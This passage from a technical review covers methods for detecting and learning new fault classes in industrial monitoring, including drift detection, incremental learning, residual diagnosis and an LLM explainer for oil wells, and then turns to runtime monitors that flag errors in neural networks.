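With 1,000 normal windows for every fault window, D must be at least 26σ. A distance score would easily detect a fault at 10σ, but k-means would split the normal class in two and group the fault with one of the halves. Clustering only the held cases reduces the problem. If they include five stray windows for every fault window, and the stray windows form a single cloud, the minimum D falls to about 2.6σ.

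A tight cluster isn't proof of a new fault either, since a lorry that passes the pump house every morning would also produce similar windows. Before adding a class, engineers should check that its cases come from separate events and inspect a few of them.

Category discovery goes further by training a network to sort unlabelled data into both known and new classes. Safaei and Patel (2026) explain in *Video Generalized Category Discovery* why such networks favour known classes. Labelled examples come only from known classes and provide a strong training signal. For unlabelled examples, the network trains partly on its own predictions, so an early prediction that puts a new action in a known class can reinforce itself.

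Their method, VideoGCD, adds eight small subnetworks to a pretrained video network and reserves half for known classes and half for new ones. They tested it on collections of human actions, with about half the classes labelled in part and the other half without any labels:

| Accuracy | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, SimGCD (an earlier method) | 87.9% | 52.7% |
| UCF-101, VideoGCD | 92.6% | 65.8% |
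| HMDB-51, SimGCD | 70.6% | 27.4% |
| HMDB-51, VideoGCD | 71.2% | 33.4% |

The gap between known and new classes remains large, and little of the improvement comes from the part of the method that targets the bias. Adapting more of the pretrained network raised SimGCD's accuracy on new UCF-101 classes from 52.7% to 61.2% without the new subnetworks. The loss term that reserves subnetworks for new classes added 0.9 points on UCF-101 and 0.1 on HMDB-51.

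These results also depend on giving the network the total number of classes. When Safaei and Patel estimated that number instead, VideoGCD's accuracy on new classes fell to 62.1% on UCF-101 and 27.2% on HMDB-51. Plant operators wouldn't know the number of future faults, and new faults would be far rarer than the new actions in these collections. The training loss also rewards an even spread of predictions over all classes. On pump data, that would push the network toward dividing normal running into several classes that don't correspond to any real difference.

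### Drift or a new class

Wear and new faults both make recent windows look unusual. The monitor should adapt to harmless wear but keep reporting a new fault until someone has confirmed and named it.

*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) assigns the two tasks to two copies of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it. Inputs unlike the training data usually have larger reconstruction errors.

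- **Drift:** for each new batch, the software compares 30 randomly chosen errors with 30 earlier ones and repeats the comparison 15 times. If more than 30% of the comparisons show a significant increase, it reports drift and retrains this copy on the new batch.
- **Novelty:** the other copy doesn't change when drift occurs. It reports an input as unknown if the reconstruction error is improbable given the errors in the first batch. Engineers retrain it only after they confirm a new class.

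If a new fault triggers a drift report, the drift copy absorbs it immediately, but the novelty copy can still detect it. Komorniczak tested the design on artificial data streams, each with 40,000 inputs and 50 features. The table shows the results for streams with nine new classes, alongside those of MINAS, an older method that clusters unexplained inputs and compares the cluster centres with those of known classes.

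| Separation between classes | Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Two autoencoders | 41% | 17% |
| Small | MINAS | 5% | 2% |
| Large | Two autoencoders | 95% | 15% |
| Large | MINAS | 87% | 2% |

The two-autoencoder design has one of the best average ranks for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting known inputs and detecting new ones. But at one window per second, a false alarm rate of 15% would produce more than 500 false alarms an hour. MINAS would be the better choice for a plant whose new faults are very different from the known classes.

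None of the streams in the novelty test contained drift, so the results don't show whether the design can tell drift from a new class. The novelty copy would probably start to flag worn but healthy pumps as novel, since it still compares them with the first batch. On other streams that did contain drift, Komorniczak measured only whether the method detected a change, and counted the arrival of a new class as a kind of drift. All the changes were sudden, whereas pumps wear gradually.

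### Retraining without losing old classes

A network trained further on only a new class tends to forget the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Class Incremental Fault Diagnosis under Limited Fault Data*, using recordings from an industrial flow facility at Cranfield University. They added one class at a time until there were five. With plain further training, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, 33.3%, 25% and 20%. A classifier would get exactly these scores by giving every case the same label, in this case presumably that of the newest class.

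Their own method, SCLIFD, works as follows in each session:

1. Combine the new examples with a small store of old ones.
2. Retrain the feature network with a contrastive loss, here applied to all classes.
3. Add a distillation loss, which penalises the network for changing how similar examples are to one another. A frozen copy of the previous network provides the target similarities.
4. Store examples from the edge of each class, where misclassifications are most common.
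5. Train a balanced random forest, a set of decision trees that each receive equal numbers of common and rare examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested SCLIFD on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They added two classes per session, with only 20 training examples of each fault. iCaRL, an older method, also stores old examples.

| Classes so far | Plain further training | iCaRL | SCLIFD |
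|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 46.8% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 31.8% | 58.2% | 94.1% |
| 8 | 14.2% | 54.1% | 72.3% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 51.6% | 62.9% |

SCLIFD forgets much less, but with ten classes it still mislabels more than a third of the test cases. Its accuracy depends heavily on which examples it stores. With ten classes, accuracy was 32.3% with random selection, 60.5% with selection near each class centre, and 62.9% with selection at the edge. However, edge selection starts with the example farthest from the class mean, so the software is likely to keep a window that a technician has mislabelled.

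The store has a fixed size K, so with t classes each class keeps K/t examples. A store of 100 examples holds 50 per class with two classes but only ten per class with ten. This limit makes little sense for rare faults, because thirty windows of bearing-fault data take up almost no space. A plant can keep all of them and limit only the normal class.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old classes without storing examples. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that the old classes depend on:

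L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)².

Here θ* contains the old weights, F_i measures how sensitive the old predictions are to weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is an average over the old training data, so if only 30 of 100,000 windows are bearing failures, those windows contribute 0.03% of its terms. A weight that matters only for bearing failures may therefore get little protection.

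SCLIFD's tests cover only some of the steps that follow an alarm. Every new class arrives with correct labels, so the tests leave out detecting the class, grouping its cases and labelling them within a budget. The classifier also has no "unknown" output, so the results don't show whether it would mistake the next new fault for a known one.

Retraining changes the features, so class means and thresholds from the old network no longer apply. Engineers have to recompute them on held-out recordings, for example with conformal methods, even though the new class has few examples to hold out. They should also retest the new version on every known rare fault before installing it.

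### The whole sequence on photographs of wildlife

Tematelewo used a benchmark called Novel-SS to test detection, labelling and retraining together. The thesis dates from September 2024 but was not posted to the preprint server arXiv until October 2026. Novel-SS contains 163,560 photographs from automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. The training images show ten known species, such as zebras and giraffes, standing or moving in daylight. Each image shows only one species and one activity.

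There are five types of novelty: new species, known species together, new activities (eating or resting), both known activities together, and new conditions (night, dawn or dusk, snow, and fog). Each trial contains at most one type and has three phases:

1. The system processes 500 ordinary images.
2. It processes 1,500 images in batches of ten, and about 40% of the images are novel. It may request labels for up to five images per batch, or 750 in total.
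3. It processes 1,000 more images with the same share of novel ones, without labels or further training. This phase measures what it has learned.

Tematelewo's baseline system, DCA-SS, first estimates the type of novelty in each image. It uses the logits for species and activity and a density estimate for lighting and weather. The logits should be low for unfamiliar objects if the familiarity hypothesis is right. A small classifier, trained on a few examples of novelty set aside for the purpose, combines these signals.

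The system then compares the novelty scores of the latest 40 images with those of the first 300, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the gap is large enough, the system starts requesting labels for the five highest-scoring images in each batch. At the end of the second phase, it updates the network once with EWC.

The table compares DCA-SS with the same network without detection or updating. F1 is an average over species, or over activities in the two activity trials.

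| Trial | Labels requested | AUROC for novel images | F1 on novel images, without and with DCA-SS | F1 on known images, without and with DCA-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No novelty | 570 | – | – | 83%, 84% |
| New species | 720 | 83% | 5%, 7% | 84%, 88% |
| Known species together | 735 | 96% | 46%, 60% | 85%, 82% |
| New activities | 735 | 71% | 17%, 19% | 87%, 86% |
| Known activities together | 0 | 0% | 68%, 70% | 86%, 86% |
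| Dawn or dusk | 735 | 84% | 47%, 49% | 84%, 84% |
| Night | 740 | 100% | 29%, 32% | 81%, 81% |
| Snow | 735 | 74% | 74%, 74% | 84%, 85% |
| Fog | 745 | 56% | 77%, 78% | 83%, 82% |

DCA-SS detected new species fairly well but barely learned to name them. After 720 labels, the average F1 on images with new species rose only from 5% to 7%. Tematelewo attributes this to the system completely failing to recognise the rare ones, even though the update gave rare classes extra weight. The second phase had about 600 novel images for 13 new species, an average of 46 per species, and some species were much rarer than others.

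The labels may not have caused the small gain. In the trial with both known activities together, F1 on novel images rose by two points even though DCA-SS never requested a label. The system also adjusts its predictions to fit the type of novelty it suspects, which can improve F1 without any learning. When Tematelewo supplied perfect detection in that trial, 750 labels raised F1 on novel images to 74%, while F1 on known images fell to 84%.

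The clearest success came with images that showed different known species together, which required no new class. The main change was to drop the assumption that every animal in an image belongs to the same species. The system's average error in counting animals in novel images fell from 7.6 to 2.5. Correctly identifying the type of novelty seems to have helped more than training on new labels.

A false alarm can waste labels and also make the network worse at recognizing known activities. In the trial without novelty, DCA-SS requested 570 labels, all for ordinary images, and then updated the network. F1 for known activities fell from 95% to 88%. Tematelewo had set the test to raise a false alarm in 10% of simulated trials, so this false alarm may have been bad luck.

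A false alarm may also have helped in the fog trial. The 745 labels imply that requests began after the first ten images of the second phase, when only about four of the latest 40 images could have been foggy. The system barely distinguished foggy images from clear ones, with an AUROC of 56%.

The initial training and calibration took two and a half days on four graphics processors, and Tematelewo considered updating the network after every batch to require too much computation. The network therefore learned nothing from the labels until the second phase ended. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together generally performed poorly, even with a correction for class imbalance. The best variant overall used EWC to update only the final layers.

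Tematelewo suggests using a few labels to confirm an alarm before acting on it. In these trials, about ten would have been enough. If 40% of the images were novel, ten images chosen at random would all be ordinary only 0.6% of the time, so the system could have stopped after those ten labels and saved the other 560. On a pump, where novel windows are far rarer, the check would have to use the windows that triggered the alarm.

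## Diagnosing known and unknown faults in machines and process plants

Engineers who monitor a machine know the physical laws that connect its sensor readings, which gives them evidence that wildlife photographs don't provide. In a pump, these laws link speed, pressure, flow and motor current. Classical fault diagnosis relies on them, and learned classifiers are now often used alongside it.

### Comparing the plant with a model

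A model of the healthy plant predicts each sensor's reading. The residual is the measured value minus the prediction, r = y − ŷ. According to *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019), this method requires analytical redundancy, meaning that the model and the sensors together give more than one way to work out the same quantity. Engineers also need a statistical test to decide when a residual has changed significantly, since models are inexact and sensors are noisy.

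Suppose the model predicts a motor current of 10.0 amperes for the pump's speed and flow, and the sensor reads 10.6. If the residual of a healthy pump averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.15 amperes, this residual of 0.6 is four standard deviations above the mean. The model accounts for speed, so a change of speed that would trigger a detector trained on raw readings should leave the residual near zero.

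Several residuals together can locate a fault. The table shows which faults affect which residuals on the pump:

| Residual | Flow meter error | Pressure sensor error | Bearing friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, predicted from speed and pressure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motor current, predicted from speed and flow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pressure, predicted from speed and motor current | No | Yes | Yes |

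If only the flow and current residuals are large, the flow meter is the likely cause. Bearing friction can't explain the flow residual, and a pressure sensor error can't explain the current residual. If all three are large, no single fault in the table fits, so the pump has either two faults or a new one.

This reasoning requires no recorded examples of faults, which makes it attractive for rare ones. But a new fault that affects only flow and current would look exactly like a flow meter error, so absorption can happen here too.

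Real patterns are also less consistent. *A Realistic Simulation Testbed of A Turbocharged Spark-Ignited Engine System* (2020) describes nine residuals for a simulated car engine on a standard driving cycle. Which residuals crossed their thresholds depended on the size of the fault, whether it began suddenly or slowly, and how the engine was running. A small residual is therefore only weak evidence that a fault is absent.

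### What a learned classifier adds

Learned components can predict the sensor values or interpret the residuals. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) takes the first approach, combining physical knowledge with a neural network. It also describes an earlier method that uses both components, in which the residuals first narrow down the possible faults and learned anomaly classifiers then rank the known ones.

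In *Hybrid Deep Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020), Arias Chao, Goebel and colleagues measured how much residuals help a learned detector. They trained detectors only on 20 simulated flights of a healthy jet engine, then tested them on four flights in which the high-pressure compressor lost between 0.5% and 2% of its efficiency. The table shows the accuracy of three detectors.

| Input to the detector | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | One-class support vector machine |
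|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings | 24.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Residuals | 98.7% | 99.3% | 79.5% |
| Variables from a calibrated engine model | 100.0% | 99.1% | 96.2% |

Only about 60 of the 740 test points were healthy, so a detector that labeled every point healthy would be about 8% accurate. The detectors that used raw readings did little better, probably because changes in altitude and speed affected the readings more than the fault did. When Arias Chao and colleagues restricted the data to flight above 25,000 feet, where conditions vary less, accuracy on raw readings rose sharply.

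Residuals don't help every detector, however. A fourth, a hierarchical extreme learning machine, scored only 8.5% with them. The test is also a weak measure of false alarms, since even a detector with none in 60 healthy points could have a false alarm rate of up to 5%.

Residuals located the compressor fault poorly. Five of them deviated, including those for the temperatures behind both turbines, even though the turbines were healthy. Engineers call this smearing. The calibrated model avoided it by continually adjusting ten parameters, such as the efficiency of each component, so that its predictions matched the readings. Of these parameters, only the high-pressure compressor's efficiency looked abnormal.

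This result depends on an unusually good model. It uses the same variables as C-MAPSS, the simulator that generated the data, and the simulated sensors had no added noise. The faults most likely to be new to a plant are those that the model has no parameter for. Arias Chao and colleagues did not test such faults, and they expect the model to locate them less well.

### Plants with several operating modes

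Many plants have no accurate physical model, so a classifier has to learn from the readings how the plant behaves in each operating mode. Suppose normal readings of one pump feature centre on 0 at low speed and on 10 at high speed, each with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that fits one distribution to equal numbers of readings from both speeds estimates a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.1. A new fault that gives a reading of 5 then looks normal, although it is five standard deviations from the normal mean at either speed.

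Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, solve this by giving each class one cluster per operating mode:

1. Train a network to classify the known conditions, with a loss term that pulls examples towards their cluster centres.
2. Split the correctly classified examples of each class into as many clusters as there are modes. This needs the number of modes but not their labels.
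3. Give each cluster its own mean and covariance matrix, and fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances, as OpenMax does.
4. For a new sample, find the nearest cluster in the predicted class. Report an unknown fault if the curve gives a high enough probability that the sample is an outlier.

The new method averaged 98.0% accuracy in 18 tests on the Tennessee Eastman simulation of a chemical plant, with 13 known conditions. Each test combined two operating modes, which differed in product mix or production rate, with one fault absent from training. MSP, the best of six older scores, reached 82.9%, and OpenMax reached 73.2%.

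Nearly all the difference came from how often the methods accepted unknown faults as known conditions. The new method did so for 1.3% of unknown faults. Li and colleagues put the average for the older scores above 50%, although MSP's accuracy implies at most about 40%. All the methods reported only 1% to 2% of known conditions as unknown faults.

The clusters matter more for some faults than for others. Without them, average accuracy fell to 89.9%. Accuracy in one test fell from 98.4% to 56.5%, about the accuracy of a monitor that never reports an unknown fault. But in six of the 18 tests, accuracy was slightly higher without the clusters.

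The researchers also tested the method on a physical rig with a heating loop and a cooling loop, where the faults were a blocked pump and a blocked pipe. The method reached 99.7%, and an older score called ViM reached 99.5%, compared with only 73.9% on the simulated plant. The method's large advantage in simulation may therefore not carry over to real equipment.

All the tests used the same modes as training. If a plant started to run in a new mode, the monitor would probably report healthy operation as an unknown fault. Clustering also splits the examples of rare faults. If 30 bearing failures were spread evenly over two speeds, engineers would have to estimate a mean, a covariance matrix and a Weibull curve from the 15 examples in each cluster. The simulation supplied more than a thousand samples of each fault in each mode, so the tests didn't measure how well this works with so few examples.

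### Bearings under new speeds and loads

In *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), Zhu, Long and Yuan study conditions that change between training and use. Their method builds physical knowledge about vibration into the network's first layer, which contains wavelet filters that each respond to a short burst of vibration around one frequency. Training can adjust the frequency and duration of each filter but not its general shape. Later layers give more weight to informative frequency bands and combine each sample with its ten nearest neighbours.

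The monitor then measures the distance d₁ to the nearest class centre and the distance d₂ to the second nearest. It reports an unknown fault if a sample fails either of two tests:

- **Relative test:** d₁/d₂ is greater than 0.3.
- **Absolute test:** d₁ is greater than 3σ, where σ is a learned width for the nearest class.

A sample with distances of 1 and 10 has a ratio of 0.1 and passes the relative test. A sample with distances of 4 and 10 has a ratio of 0.4 and counts as unknown. A sample with distances of 50 and 500 also has a ratio of 0.1, so only the absolute test can reject it.

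The absolute test is probably looser than an ordinary three-sigma rule, which uses the standard deviation. On its own, the loss term that fits σ is smallest when σ is √2 times the root-mean-square distance of training examples from their centre, which puts the cutoff at 4.2 times that distance. Another loss term can shrink σ where classes lie close together. If σ does not shrink much, the relative test decides most of the difficult cases, and it can misclassify a known fault as new when two known faults have similar vibration.

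Zhu and colleagues report an H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known conditions and accuracy on unknown faults. A score of 80% could mean 80% on both, or 100% on one and 67% on the other, so it doesn't show which error is more common.

The evaluation used two public bearing datasets. For the one from Case Western Reserve University, researchers machined defects into the bearings with electrical discharges. The new method's H-score was between 94.6% and 98.5% in eight tests, but the bearing speeds in training and testing differed by less than 4%, and the best older method was often within half a percentage point.

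On the Paderborn dataset, where speed and load changed more, the H-score ranged from 79.7% to 98.8%. The lowest score came when only the force on the bearing rose, from 400 to 1,000 newtons. When the force rose by the same amount and the torque also fell, the score was 97.9%. The size of a change in operating conditions is therefore a poor predictor of the monitor's performance.

Zhu and colleagues chose the relative threshold of 0.3 by comparing scores on three of the eight Paderborn tests, then reported results on all eight. Plant operators can't tune a threshold this way because they have no examples of the plant's future faults.

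In one Case Western test, the "unknown" faults included a defect 0.021 inches across on the bearing's inner ring, although the training data contained a 0.007-inch defect on the same ring. The method had its highest score on this test. But "unknown" is less useful to a repair crew than "inner-ring defect, larger than any on record", which the monitor has enough information to report.

### Naming the family of a new fault

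A monitor could give that kind of answer if its labels formed a hierarchy. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (Sergin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-level hierarchy for defects in hot-rolled steel. Overfill, for example, is a family with black, white and light types. The 3,732 images come from a real inspection system. The reported counts of 18 to 135 images per type are too small to add up to that total, so the true imbalance is unclear.

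Ordinary training gives the correct type a target of 1 and every other type 0. Sergin and colleagues instead use soft labels, which give some weight to related types. For an image of type i, the target for type k is

l_k(i) = exp(−βd(k, i)) / Σ_j exp(−βd(j, i)).

The distance d is 0 for the same type, 0.5 for another type in the same family and 1 for a type in another family. With β = 10, a defect with two other types in its family and ten types outside it has a target of 98.6% for its own type, 0.66% for each of the two and 0.004% for each of the ten. These targets train the network to rank a type from the same family second.

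The novelty score uses the same weights:

s(x) = −Σ_k l_k(ŷ) log p_k(x),

where ŷ is the predicted type. An image scores higher if the network is unsure, or if its next guesses come from the wrong families. As β grows, the score becomes equivalent to MSP.

The researchers held out four types in turn. With ordinary labels, MSP had an AUROC above 90% for black overfill, around 80% for two others and about 70% for the fourth, which had only 18 images and no related types. The hierarchy raised the AUROC for all four types, and also helped when they replaced MSP with a Mahalanobis score. However, they report results for values of β that had worked well on these same held-out types.

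Sergin and colleagues did not test whether the monitor can identify the family of a new defect, and they list this as future work. A simple approach would be to add up the probabilities within each family. If an image gets 45% for white overfill and 40% for light overfill, the monitor could report "overfill, type uncertain" with 85% confidence.

Their results suggest that a new defect that is easy to detect may be hard to assign to a family. The novelty score works partly because the network's predictions follow the hierarchy less neatly for new defects than for known ones, but naming a new defect's family requires those predictions to fall mostly within the right family.

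### A language model for oil-well faults

*An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (Lopes, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model to explain faults and name new ones. The model is meant to work alongside existing detectors and classifiers. The data came from four pressure and temperature sensors per well in 3W, a public collection of oil-well recordings.

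Software first summarises each segment of the signal in numbers and words, such as how far the pressure moved, in which direction and how fast. The language model receives this summary instead of the raw signal and compares it with written profiles of the known fault classes. It then returns its three best candidates with reasons. For a novel fault, it also proposes a name.

Lopes and colleagues tested novelty detection by removing the profiles of some classes and then presenting segments from those classes. The model flagged 548 of the 611 segments (89.7%) as new. It flagged only 6 of the 11 segments from the rarest class, ice-like hydrate plugs in the service line, though 11 segments are too few for a precise estimate. It assigned the other five to known classes, three to a valve fault and two to a rapid loss of production.

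All 611 segments came from hidden classes, so a program that labeled every segment "new" would have scored 100%. The test can't measure how often the model labels a known fault as new, and other results suggest this could happen often. With all nine profiles available, the model ranked the correct class first for only 35% of 191 segments and in the top three for 64%. When Lopes and colleagues gave it correct labels to check, it rejected 49 of 149.

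Missing data also made some hidden faults easier to flag. In many recordings, the sensors at the bottom of the well stop reporting when the fault begins, and the model's description of the new fault was partly a loss of signal. Lopes and colleagues found this pattern mainly in four classes, where the model flagged 96% of segments, compared with 78% in the other three. They acknowledge that the overall rate mixes detection of faults with detection of sensor failures.

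Removing a profile doesn't make a fault entirely new to a language model either, since its training data probably covered hydrates and valve failures. Its proposed names were consistent enough to suggest a common label for five of the seven hidden classes, but for a sudden rise in water content it produced 51 different names for 51 segments. Lopes and colleagues ran the model once per segment, did not compare it with simpler methods, and had no expert check the explanations. The study therefore supports using a language model to draft descriptions for engineers, but not to decide whether a fault is new.

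### What industrial benchmarks leave out

A defect machined into a bearing has its full size from the first recording, while natural wear starts below the detection limit and grows. Benchmarks with machined defects can show whether a monitor separates damaged bearings from healthy ones, but not how early it would detect natural wear.

The test sets also contain far too many unknown faults. In the multimode tests on the simulated chemical plant, they made up over 40% of the samples. The new method reported 1.1% of known conditions as unknown, which hardly affects accuracy in such a test. If one sample in 10,000 were unknown, fewer than one in a hundred of its "unknown" reports would be correct. A plant sampled every three minutes, as in the simulation, would get about five false reports a day.

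Few studies combine unknown faults with real imbalance. The steel images come closest, but every image shows a suspected defect, so they lack a normal majority like the pump's, where 999 of every 1,000 windows are normal. Their AUROC also pools all the known defects, so it can't show whether the rarest ones were most likely to be mistaken for new faults. SCLIFD, which adds fault classes over time, learned from as few as 20 examples per fault but had no "unknown" output. None of these experiments measures how often a monitor reports a rare known fault as new when most of the data come from normal operation.

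The steel and oil-well studies used recordings from working equipment, but all the tests took place afterwards on stored data. A field trial would need a large fleet. If 2% of diagnosed faults are of a new type, as in the pump manufacturer's log, engineers would have to diagnose about 1,500 faults to collect 30 new ones.

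## What changes when the monitored system is itself a learned model

Engineers know a pump's parts and the physics that connects its sensor readings, but they know much less about why a neural network gives a particular output. A monitor for a network can use the same novelty scores and thresholds as one for a pump, but faults are harder to define, and the monitor often depends on the network it is meant to check.

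### No independent source for the right output

A residual compares a sensor reading with the prediction of a physical model. For the network that finds runways in camera images, the equivalent of that prediction would be a second source for the runway's position in the image. Engineers seldom have one, because they use neural networks for tasks they can't describe with explicit rules. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) describes the lack of a clear behavioural specification as one of the main challenges in designing monitors for neural networks. Existing monitors therefore compare data from a new input with data from training, instead of comparing the output with a rule.

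A monitor can apply some partial rules, such as counting how often an object's label changes. It can also check that a runway doesn't jump across the image between frames and that its outline has a plausible shape. These checks catch some errors, but engineers have to design them separately for each application.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal without such rules. Let f(x) be the network's output and Ω(x) the correct one. The model's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), and every other input is out-of-model-scope. During deployment, engineers know f(x) but not Ω(x), so the monitor has to predict whether the two differ.

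Such a monitor is easier to test than a novelty detector in one respect. Engineers can run the network on labelled images and use its errors as real examples of what the monitor should catch, at least for familiar inputs.

### Errors that depend on the input

A network can misread one image and get the next one right without any change inside it, whereas a failing bearing affects every window of data until someone replaces it. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR10 image classifier whose accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness factor, 55.2% when they tripled it and 37.9% when they quadrupled it.

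Dario and colleagues use the term "data threat" for an input that could make a network fail. Not every threat causes an error. For example, the network still classified four in five of the moderately brightened images correctly. It is also hard to define which inputs are out-of-distribution. Each output is either right or wrong, but no brightness level clearly separates familiar images from novel ones.

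The alarm rule may also have to change, because a rule that waits for several high scores in a row would miss a single misread image. After a failure, the team has to retrain the network, add training data or stop using it under those conditions, because there is no part to replace.

### When novelty and error come apart

Suppose a network processes 10,000 inputs. It gets 3% of the 9,900 familiar inputs wrong (297 errors) and 60% of the 100 novel inputs wrong (60 errors). A perfect novelty detector rejects exactly the novel inputs, so it catches 60 of the 357 errors, or 17%, and also rejects 40 correct outputs. The error rate among accepted outputs falls only from 3.6% to 3%.

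A novel input is twenty times as likely to cause an error as a familiar one, but there are 99 times as many familiar inputs. If ν is the share of novel inputs and e_novel and e_familiar are the two error rates, the share of errors that a perfect novelty detector catches is

ν e_novel / [ν e_novel + (1 − ν) e_familiar].

With the same error rates of 60% and 3%, this gives:

| Share of inputs that are novel | Share of errors caught |
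|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

A test set in which half the inputs are novel therefore makes novelty detection look like a nearly complete solution to errors.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well novelty detection works as a substitute for error detection. They took three image collections and paired each with nine sets of unusual images:

- Three sets contained classes that the network had not learned.
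- Three contained familiar images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels.
- Three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail.

The researchers ran 54 tests, using two networks for each of the 27 pairs. They first simulated a perfect novelty detector using the true labels. In the median test with new classes, it caught less than 93% of the errors because the network also misclassified familiar images. It did worse on altered images and attacks.

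Even 93% is much higher than a team should expect in use. For a network that is 93.7% accurate on familiar images, the formula gives 94% if half the images are of new classes, but only 0.16% if one in 10,000 is.

The researchers then compared six real monitors: MSP, energy, a variant of each that first clips the highest activations (ReAct), the Mahalanobis score, and Outside-the-Box, which stores the range of each feature. They ranked the monitors once by how well each found unusual images and once by how well each found errors. For each pair, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one monitor was consistently better across the 54 tests.

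Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out as much at finding unusual images. The benefit of clipping activations was also clearer in the error ranking. The two rankings differed because a novelty test rewards a monitor for rejecting a brightened image that the network classified correctly and penalises it for rejecting a familiar image that the network misclassified. An error test does the opposite.

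The comparison is limited because every monitor except Outside-the-Box used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which engineers can find only if they have labelled examples of the unusual images.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies that support *VOLTA*'s point that good novelty scores are poor at finding errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing a classifier on familiar and novel inputs together, because a deployed system has to handle both.

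There are still good reasons to detect novelty. If an input belongs to a class the network has never learned, the output can't be right, so rejecting it never discards a correct answer. Engineers can also measure the error rate on familiar inputs in advance, whereas the 60% for novel inputs in the example is only an assumption, and the rate could be 100% for the next kind of novel input. The team can also use novelty alarms to decide which data to collect, but a low confidence score on a blurred, familiar image doesn't help with that. Engineers should therefore set a separate target for each task and not use the novelty detection rate as a measure of safety.

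### Storing patterns of active neurons

Activation monitors look inside the network for signs of an unusual decision. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons are active. Their method relies on the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so every neuron is either on (above zero) or off:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep those it classifies correctly.
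2. For each image, write down a 1 for every active neuron in a layer near the output and a 0 for every inactive one.
3. Store these patterns separately for each class.
4. In use, compare the new image's pattern with those of the predicted class. Raise an alarm if it differs from every stored pattern in more than γ positions.

The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two patterns differ. If the only stored pattern is 0110 and a new image gives 1100, the distance is 2, so the monitor raises an alarm at γ = 1 but not at γ = 2.

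The choice of γ matters a great deal. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, the published percentages correspond to these counts for 10,000 test images, of which the network misclassified 119:

| Tolerance γ | Images flagged | Of these, misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

A higher tolerance makes each alarm more reliable but misses most of the errors.

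The best-known result comes from German traffic signs. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor for only the stop sign, using the 21 of 84 neurons in one layer that most influenced the output. At γ = 3, the monitor flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. At γ = 0, it flagged 32.92%, and the network had misclassified 10.13% of those.

This was useful early evidence that stored patterns can reveal errors, but the test was probably very small. The percentages at all four tolerances are consistent with a test of 240 images, with 11 flagged at γ = 3 and 6 of those misclassified. If so, the true share of flagged images that are misclassified could be anywhere from 28% to 79%, the same range as for the 6 detections in 11 oil-well cases.

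Class imbalance affects these monitors too. With 21 neurons there are about 2.1 million possible patterns, and each stored pattern covers up to 1,562 of them at γ = 3. Thirty bearing failures can therefore cover at most 2.2% of all patterns. The 99,900 normal windows could in principle cover every pattern, although many windows would produce the same one. The monitor is therefore more likely to flag a genuine bearing failure as unusual, and more likely to miss a novel fault that the classifier labels "normal".

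### Drawing boxes around feature values

On-off patterns don't record how active a neuron is. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead store the lowest and highest value of each neuron. The later active-monitoring framework, in which people supply labels on request, builds on this idea.

In a small worked example, five training inputs of one class give values between 0 and 0.04 in one neuron and between 0.27 and 0.39 in another. These ranges form a box. The monitor accepts a new input of that class with the values (0.03, 0.35) and rejects one with (0.03, 0.45), even though both have the same on-off pattern.

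A single box around a class can contain a lot of empty space, so Henzinger and colleagues first divide each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. In an example from Wu and colleagues with five points in two dimensions, two small boxes have an eighth of the area of one large box, which leaves a much smaller region where a novel input would go unnoticed.

The boxes also take little compute to use. On a laptop, a box monitor watching four layers checked 10,000 digit images in about 2 seconds. The on-off method needed 17 seconds for one layer and ran out of memory when Henzinger and colleagues tried it on a layer with 84 neurons.

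The monitor always accepts the inputs used to build its boxes, so false alarms on new images mean that the boxes don't cover the whole class. This happened with the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class. Henzinger and colleagues responded by using fewer clusters and enlarging every box by 10%.

For rare faults, the boxes have the same weakness as the clusters in active monitoring, because thirty examples seldom include a class's true extremes. Engineers would have to enlarge the box for bearing failures far more than the box for normal operation.

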